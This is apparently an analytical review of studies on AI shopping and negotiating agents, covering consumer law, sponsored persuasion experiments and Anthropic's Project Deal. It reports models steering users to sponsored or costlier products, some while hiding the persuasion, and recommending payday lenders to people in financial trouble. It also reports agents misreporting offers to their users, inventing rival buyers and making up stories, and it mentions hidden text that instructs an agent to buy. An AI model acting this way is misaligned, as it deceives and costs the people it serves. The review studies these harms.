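An agent's recommendations may also depend on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent provided by a shop or platform to rented bowling shoes because it is convenient and fits the place, but the customer has little say in its design. Users can instead bring their own agent and use it in many shops. LaMontagne explains in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that a platform's agent has better access to the platform's data but may favour the platform's products and never show a competitor's.

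Some platforms' agents also look outside the platform's own store. Guo and colleagues report that Amazon's Shop Direct includes more than 100 million products from outside merchants, and that its Buy for Me service can buy tens of millions of them for customers. Amazon still decides which merchants to include and how to rank them.

Using one's own agent reduces this conflict of interest, but the model will still make errors such as favouring the top row. The company that provides the agent may also have its own commercial interests, and a later section covers models told to promote particular products. The agent can withhold some information from the shop, though Alavi and Nozari's results suggest that its questions may reveal much of it.

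Users also need shops to give their agents access. LaMontagne reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping tool on Amazon, after allegations that the tool had accessed the site without Amazon's permission. If shops can generally refuse outside agents, many buyers will have to use the shop's own agent or do without one.

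### Consumer law when software makes the purchase

EU consumer law assumes that a person decides what to buy. Sellers must give buyers certain information before a sale, and courts judge whether a sales practice is unfair by its effect on an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed, reasonably observant and circumspect". If an agent reads the page and places the order, the buyer may never see the information or the sales pitch.

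The law is hardest to apply to tactics that influence agents but would have little effect on people. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using designs that impair users' ability to make free and informed decisions. It is unclear how this applies to wording that changes an agent's choice when no user has read it. Some tactics are plainly attacks, such as hidden text instructing an agent to buy a product. But a claim like "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" may be true and harmless to a human reader, and still lead an agent to pay more.

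The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts model laws, has proposed barring businesses from designing their online interfaces in ways likely to materially distort or impair a digital assistant's ability to do its job. Its model rules would also stop sellers from blocking consumers' assistants without good reason. Limiting bulk buying of concert tickets might be a good reason, but keeping customers away from cheaper rivals presumably would not. To enforce the rule on interface design, regulators would need evidence of what distorts an assistant's choices, and that evidence could go out of date whenever a developer updates the model.

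Buyers also need protection from their own agents. Much of consumer law applies just before and after a sale, but someone who delegates makes the important decisions earlier, when choosing an agent and setting its budget and preferences. The right to cancel an online purchase still helps if the buyer notices that something is wrong, but a buyer who never sees the alternatives may not notice. Lawmakers could therefore regulate the agents, for example by requiring them to disclose commissions and ask for approval above a spending limit.

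## Books and flights: AI advice when a seller pays for promotion

A rule that made shopping agents disclose their commissions would help buyers only if they took the disclosure into account. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average, and expected to receive it after the study. A fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. The software had picked these at random, and most participants did not know that any were sponsored.

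### Placement and persuasion

One group used an ordinary search page that listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. The other four groups asked a chatbot, which showed five books per request, with the sponsored one first. In the placement group, the chatbot showed the books' original descriptions. In the other three, it wrote its own and had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored book. One of these three groups saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In another, the chatbot also had instructions to keep people from noticing the persuasion.

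| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

If people had picked at random, about 20% would have taken a sponsored book. Listing sponsored books first made little difference, whether on the search page or in the chat. Persuasion raised the share of people who took a sponsored book by 34 points over placement alone, so it must have changed the choices of at least a third of the people in that group. The results were similar for all five models tested: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

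The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and were much more likely to link it to the reader's stated tastes. They were 55 percentage points more likely to add a caveat to a book without a sponsor, such as a warning that some readers found it slow. They rarely made claims that the catalogue contradicted. People chose sponsored books more often after conversations in which the chatbot had hedged about the others or described them flatly. But the models, rather than the researchers, determined when this happened, so the pattern does not prove that these techniques worked. The longer descriptions may also have swayed people by telling them more about one book. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot describe all five books in equal detail and with equal warmth.

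The experiment may overstate what an ordinary advertiser could achieve. The researchers instructed the models to "strongly nudge" people and, in the two versions without labels, added that participants had consented to being deceived, which may have made the models more likely to comply. They also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which a real shopper could do. But Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could match products to each customer's tastes, which might make persuasion more effective.

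### What people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Scores were low mainly because people noticed nothing. In the persuasion group without labels, 80% of the books named by those who reported bias were sponsored. In the search group, only 24% were, which is close to chance, so the people who reported bias there were probably guessing.

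Even with labels and a warning, only 40% reported any bias. Some of the others may have seen the labels but not considered labelled promotion to be bias, so the figure may understate how many noticed the promotion.

Participants' choices are a better test of the labels. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. Labels may have a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the group without labels took part in January 2026 and the group with labels in February. The label identified the promoted product, unlike the disclosure in the index-fund experiment, yet more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book.

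### Whether readers lost anything

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Afterwards, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and let them decide again.

| Group | Kept the book | Change after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, placement only | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
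| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

The differences in how many people kept their book are not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, since people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the dollar more often. If so, the chatbots changed what people wanted, or at least what they believed about the books. In the survey, people in every group were about equally confident that their book suited them, which is consistent with this conclusion. But the researchers did not measure which of the five books people preferred before the chatbots tried to persuade them, so they can't show that anyone's preference changed.

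People may instead have had no strong preference to change. The software chose the sponsored books at random, so on average they were as good as the others on the list. A reader who likes all five books about equally loses little by being steered to one of them. The dollar offer supports this explanation. About two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book that typically sold for several times as much, including in the search group, where sponsorship had hardly any effect. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. If even a freely chosen book was worth less than $1 to most people, steering can't have cost most of them more than $1.

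The dollar test also misses many losses. Suppose a reader would have picked a book worth $5 to them, but the chatbot persuades them to take one worth $2. They would keep either book over $1, so the test doesn't detect the $3 loss. Random sponsorship makes the promoted book as good as the average book on the list, which may be much worse than the one the reader would have picked. For people with strong tastes, the loss could be substantial.

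The second decision is also hard to interpret. In the persuasion group without labels, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book gave it up after the explanation, compared with 10 of about 133 in the search group. Some may have realised that the description had misled them, while others may have resented the manipulation and rejected a book they would still have enjoyed. The share keeping their book also fell by 3.2 points where the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first. Persuasion itself therefore accounts for only about 2 of the 5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

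Participants could exchange their book only for money, so anyone who now preferred another book had no way to show it. A better test would have people first rank the five books from neutral descriptions, let them swap for any of the other four at the end, and ask them a few weeks later how they liked the book they read.

### Flights at twice the price

A real sponsor may want to promote a product that is plainly a worse deal. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University and the University of Washington tested whether LLMs would recommend such a product. They set up 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking company, whose instructions encouraged but did not require the assistant to favour certain airlines that paid commission. A simulated customer then asked for a recommendation, and the assistant could choose between a sponsored flight and one at about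 half the price.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. To study this difference, Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to the recommendations:

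log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra fare ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β measures how much the cost to the customer matters, and γ measures how much the company's commission matters. An extra $700 is more than the total wealth of a customer with $500, but 0.35% of the wealth of a customer with $200,000. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission.

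Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, reran this test on GPT-3.5, an old model. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to about 90%. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. The model mostly followed the suggestion to favour sponsors when the customer could afford the fare, and was evidently not maximising the company's income. Yet a rich customer gets no more for the extra money than a poor one would.

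In another test, the customer asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Across all models, 65% of the replies that mentioned the alternative did not say it was sponsored, and 21% concealed prices. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, so a ban on false claims would not have prevented this behavior.

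The models also promoted products likely to do harm. When a customer in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, every model tested except Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. The instructions said to promote them only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in 1% of cases or fewer, so a model can follow a company's other instructions without promoting a harmful product.

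Companies can influence whether an AI assistant recommends a sponsored option, but not reliably. Telling the assistant to serve only the customer worked for many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even then. This weakens the objection that a human sales assistant would also follow the employer's suggestions, and that the fault lies with the company that gives them.

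The percentages also depend on how researchers classify the replies. Maier and colleagues had three AI models judge the same 1,000 replies from ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The strictest judge counted 47% of the replies as recommending the sponsored flight, and the most lenient counted 71%. A finding that a model recommends the sponsored flight "more than half the time" could therefore change with the choice of judge.

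### What a customer can type

Maier and colleagues also tested short requests that a customer could add to the question. The most effective asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on average across the ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table did nearly as well, cutting the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, although Maier and colleagues credit the table in their paper's title. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, with rates of 20% and 17%.

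These requests work for flights on similar schedules because customers can compare them on price alone. Novels can't be compared by such a simple rule, and customers have to suspect a problem before they think of adding a request.

The flight studies had no real customers, so they don't show how many people would have accepted the worse offer. The e-book experiment had real readers, but the sponsored books were no worse than the others. In the index-fund experiment, people took advice from a chatbot that promoted the worse product, and many of them followed the advice.

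### Higher spending on clothes

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) tested whether chatbots affect how much people spend on real purchases. They gave 265 people in a laboratory €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. They randomly assigned participants to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

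People who used the chatbots spent more than those who searched, even though they trusted the chatbots less and found the task harder. The increase was largest with the customised version, at just over €1 on average, but the clothes they bought had about the same Amazon ratings as everyone else's. In an article about the experiment, Zac and Gal suggest that the chatbots drew attention to established brands, while Amazon's own search favours best sellers. The chatbots' wording also played a part. One suggested that someone shopping for a black T-shirt should "invest just a bit more" in a shirt that would last longer.

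The evidence that people spent more is stronger than the evidence that they gained nothing from it. People rate products against their expectations, so a €9 shirt and a €14 shirt can both earn 4.3 stars even if the second lasts twice as long. No one could tell whether the extra euro was worth it until the buyers had worn the clothes for a few months.

The ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini had no instructions to raise spending, so a chatbot may cost shoppers more even without a sponsor. The choice of model alone can also change the price substantially. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models booked hotel rooms on identical tasks, and their average prices ranged from $247 to $393 a night. A fair test of advertising therefore has to compare a sponsored chatbot with the same chatbot without a sponsor, because comparing it with a search engine would mix the effect of the sponsor with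 the effect of the chatbot.

### Questions that leave something out

A sponsor could also influence a recommendation through the questions a chatbot asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tests this with simulated shoppers. One model asks the shopper a question about two products. A separate system then uses the answer to recommend one, without access to the sponsor's identity. The paper's example compares two pairs of headphones on comfort, battery life and a third feature, which is unnamed in the paper and called sound here.

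| | Sound | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

Suppose a shopper's judgement depends 68% on sound, 22% on comfort and 10% on battery life. After a small deduction for B's higher price, A is worth 0.76 to this shopper and B is worth 0.52. If B's maker is the sponsor, the chatbot can ask whether comfort or battery life matters more. The shopper truthfully answers comfort, and the chatbot recommends B. Another shopper who cares most about comfort would give the same answer, and B is better for that shopper, so the conversation alone can't show whether the recommendation was good.

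In 40 test cases, the system recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. A mild instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but asked the model to stay helpful, did not change the choices. The model still asked about both features that mattered in 39 of the 40 cases. When the instruction explicitly said to leave out the rival's best feature, the system recommended the sponsored product 70% of the time. The shopper was worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

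The test used invented shoppers, tastes and products, and the products all followed a single template. It therefore shows that one-sided questions can mislead an honest recommender, but not that any company uses such questions or that real shoppers would be worse off because of them. Real shoppers might also mention, without being asked, that they care about sound. In the simulation, asking a neutral second question whenever the first answer left too much uncertainty removed almost all of the loss.

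### Advertising and the limits of labels

AI companies already sell advertisements. Maier and colleagues report that Google began showing them with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to 11 more countries by December. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and its advertising revenue reportedly reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks. Salvi and colleagues note that AI companies had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

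None of these experiments tested the advertisements that Google or OpenAI sell. A company can show an advertisement separately from the chatbot's answer, or it can let the sponsor influence the answer. The e-book results suggest that this difference matters more than whether the product is labeled. With placement but no persuasive text, people chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time, not significantly more often than with search. With persuasive text, they chose them 55.5% of the time, even when they had seen a warning and a label.

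Buyers can see from a label that someone paid to promote a product, but the label does not correct what the chatbot has written about the alternatives. In the e-book experiment, labels hardly changed the chatbots' descriptions. The chatbots still added caveats to the other four books, which had no label to warn readers, and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Labels may have more effect when AI agents do the shopping, since those in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop were less likely to buy a product marked as sponsored.

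Disclosure is still useful because few people detect the persuasion without it. Requiring it also gives regulators a rule to enforce. Wu and colleagues cite a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission objected to a site whose seemingly objective rankings depended on undisclosed payments. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that hides a sponsorship could break the law even if everything it tells customers about the product is true.

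Salvi and colleagues suggest going further by requiring companies to separate recommendations from advertising, restricting the persuasive techniques that shopping chatbots may use, or having independent auditors examine the chatbots' instructions. Separation would probably have the largest effect, but companies have a reason to resist it because it would make each advertisement less valuable to the sponsor.

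Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company had kept the two apart. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting models to include advertisements in their replies lowered performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks, so ordinary quality tests might not reveal the advertising. Reading the final recommendations might not be enough either. In the test with simulated shoppers, an AI judge checked 20 recommendations that followed one-sided questions. It found all 20 consistent with the conversation, although five were clearly worse for the shopper than the best option. Auditors would also need to see the chatbot's instructions and check which questions it failed to ask.

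## Project Deal: AI agents trading for 69 people

An agent with no sponsor can still get its user a poor deal if the agent on the other side bargains better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment that examined this using real goods and money. For a week in December 2025, agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees of its San Francisco office.

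Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each agent had a budget of $100. The employee later received this amount as a gift card, plus what the agent earned from sales and minus what it spent. The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where software picked them at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They could not consult their users, and nobody approved the deals. In the one market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

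### Four markets with the same people

The agents traded in four separate markets at once, only one of which was real. In the real market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the two mixed markets, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned which market was real only after they had judged the results of all four in a survey.

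Anthropic used the same people, goods and instructions in every market, so it could compare each person's results with Opus to their own results with Haiku. In a single mixed market, Opus users might have done better because they happened to own better things. If someone made seven deals with Opus and five with Haiku, the difference is two, however popular their belongings were. Luck still affects the results, since agents may meet in a different order each time.

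### What the stronger model gained

People made about two more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20. The reported p-values imply wide 95% confidence intervals: roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers.

In the starkest example, the same employee sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same colleague for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. In the $65 deal, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled halfway. The buyer's agent had already said it could spend up to $100.

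The $27 that the seller lost with Haiku went to the buyer. If, for example, the bicycle was worth $30 to the seller and $90 to the buyer, selling it creates $60 of value at either price. At $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer $25, and at $38 the seller gains $8 and the buyer $52. A better agent can therefore make its user richer without making the market as a whole better off.

Some of the price difference may also come from Opus finding keener buyers. Opus offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and competing agents bid it up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

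dgallitelli, a blogger who worked from the study's technical appendix, lists the average price for each pairing in the mixed markets.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $5.55 more than Opus buyers did, but the two groups bought different items. The same-item estimate of $2.45 better reflects how much the weaker model cost Haiku buyers.

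Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) suggests that people may need to negotiate with the "best" agent. If everyone did, most of the price advantage would disappear. Anthropic estimates that an item traded between two Opus agents would sell for only 23 cents more than one traded between two Haiku agents.

The extra deals could be a gain for the whole market, provided that Opus users did not take them from Haiku users. Anthropic counted 782 deals in all four markets. The table accounts for 364 of them, in the two mixed markets, which leaves 418 for the two that used only Opus. That is 27 more per market, which would fit with the stronger model creating deals. But the real market had 186 of the 418 and the other all-Opus market had 232. Since chance alone produced a gap of 46 between two markets with identical agents, it could also explain the difference of 27.

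Anthropic notes that an earlier simulation, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), reached similar conclusions about unequal agents. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal* reports that a weak buyer facing a strong seller in that study could pay 2% more. Opus buyers in Project Deal saved about 12% of the mean price. The effect may be larger in Project Deal partly because used goods have no standard retail price to limit the haggling.

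### Whether anyone noticed

Participants gave each deal a fairness rating between 1 and 7, where a rating at either end meant that one side had been treated unfairly. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage.

These ratings are a weak test. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bicycle may reasonably think the price is fair until they hear about the $65. If the two ends of the scale stand for the seller and the buyer, averaging could also hide a loss, because a person who sold for too little and paid too much would give ratings on opposite sides of 4 that cancel out.

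The survey also asked people to rank the four markets by everything their agent had bought and sold in each. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them ranked their Opus market higher. If the model made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant.

The result is not evidence that people were indifferent either, because the true share who would prefer their Opus market could be anywhere from about 41% to 78%. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the Opus market for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of all users preferred the stronger model's results, a sample of this size would reach 20 only about half the time. People also rated their satisfaction 0.2 points higher on a 7-point scale with Opus, but the data are compatible with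 anything from a slight fall to a rise of 0.7.

The loss may also have been too small to affect the rankings. Over five deals, a Haiku user would have been about $13 worse off on price, and may have cared more about getting a book they wanted. An ordinary customer would find a loss even harder to spot, because they would see only one result, while participants saw all four side by side.

### The second snowboard

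One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. The purchase matched the employee's taste, since they had once chosen the same board, but a second identical board is of little use. What someone gains from a purchase also depends on what they already have. An agent relying on a record of past choices can't tell a useful purchase from a redundant one unless the record also shows what the person still owns.

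Asking the user one question would have prevented the mistake. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents must learn when to act alone and when to defer to the user. One rule is to ask whenever the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the nuisance of a message. If an item costs $60 and there is a 10% chance that the user already has one and doesn't need another, the expected loss from buying without asking is $6. For the ping-pong balls, which cost about $3, the expected loss at the same odds would be 30 cents, which is hardly worth an interruption.

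Missing information was also the main problem in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books for employees in six offices. Each person chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, while guessing would get 22 or 23. The agent therefore started bargaining with about four in ten comparisons wrong, though Anthropic reasonably calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

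### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants in Project Deal wanted their agents to be friendly, while others, about 41% according to dgallitelli, asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not significant. Aggressive sellers' items were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less.

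Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. Project Deal alone can't establish this, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions. Nobody's agent bargained for the same item both with and without aggressive instructions. The estimate of how aggressive instructions changed what buyers paid is also very imprecise, with an implied interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. Hard bargaining could therefore have saved buyers more than Opus did.

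Project Swap offers better evidence because Anthropic reran each trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again made more difference than the instructions to how well the agents negotiated.

An experiment in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) suggests the opposite. Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. At $20,500, for example, the seller would gain $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and earned a bonus based on the gains, so they all had the same goal and differences in results could not reflect differences in taste.

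The results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents could have picked them up only from the written instructions. Numerical summaries of those instructions explained 63%, though they contain so many numbers that they can fit some variation by chance. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

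The two groups of agents worked from very different instructions, which may explain the conflict. The car traders wrote a full strategy and could test it in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. In Project Deal, most people described the negotiating style they wanted in a short interview. Claude conducted all the interviews, which may have evened out differences in how well people could write instructions for an AI.

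How well toughness works also depends on the other side's alternatives. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites research in which angry negotiators won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. An employee's agent could ignore an aggressive seller and buy one of several hundred other items. Warmth may work better in such a market. dgallitelli cites a competition with over 180,000 negotiations between agents in which warmer agents tended to do better.

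### A friendly market

Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for an agent like this. This is a stated preference with no price attached, and the participants work for the company that would sell the service. They also volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most people to let an AI trade for them.

The stakes were low because the agents were spending money that Anthropic had supplied. The traders were colleagues, and one wanted his agent to be "nice and not a haggler". No company was trying to exploit the agents' weaknesses, as sellers in a commercial market might. People might notice larger losses more easily in such a market, but the opposing agents might also be better at causing them.

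Anthropic was testing its own products, and a finding that its most capable model gets better deals is also good advertising for that model. dgallitelli notes that the company did not preregister the study or release the data. Anthropic has since replaced both models, and the size of the gap between its current ones is unknown.

### How much to leave to the agent

Users took no part in the bargaining in Project Deal, and Anthropic says companies should not deploy agents this way. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what changes when a user stays involved. In 11,200 simulated negotiations, it compared agents that had the user's preferences in their instructions with agents that could consult the user, who was played by another AI model.

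When an agent consulted its user, that side's payout rose by 13.7% on average. A conversation before the bargaining produced about half of this gain, and a user who only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you" produced none. Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, gained 19% from consultation, so consulting might help people with weaker agents catch up. But only one side had a user to consult. The largest gains came in haggling over a price and dividing $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so these gains might cancel out if both sides consulted users.

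When the user was involved, agents also misinformed or pressured that user in 14.3% of games, for instance by reporting a $48 offer as $52. Misbehaviour towards the other side, such as inventing rival buyers, roughly doubled. Neither kind was linked to better results. Having users approve each deal is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the agent may have described the deal falsely. Project Deal's agents also made things up. One said that a day out with a colleague's dog had taken a while to arrange because the agent had been busy moving house.

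*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), citing a Financial Times report, says Anthropic is now asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without treating the other side unfairly.

In the chip-trading game that Zhu and colleagues ran, groups gained most when players could delegate their moves to the AI, although more players preferred to use it as an adviser. The gain is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The rules also favoured delegation, because players had 60 seconds a turn and the AI took about ten of them to respond, which left less time to consider its advice. The AI delegates proposed trades that suited both sides, and players who weren't using the AI gained 21.6% more, whereas Opus sellers profited on price at others' expense.

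People may also treat an agent worse than they would treat its user. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, those with the AI label earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from worse terms, and the rest from being left out of deals. Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made no clear difference. In Project Deal every trader was an agent, so nobody faced this penalty, but someone who sends an agent to bargain with a human landlord or employer might.
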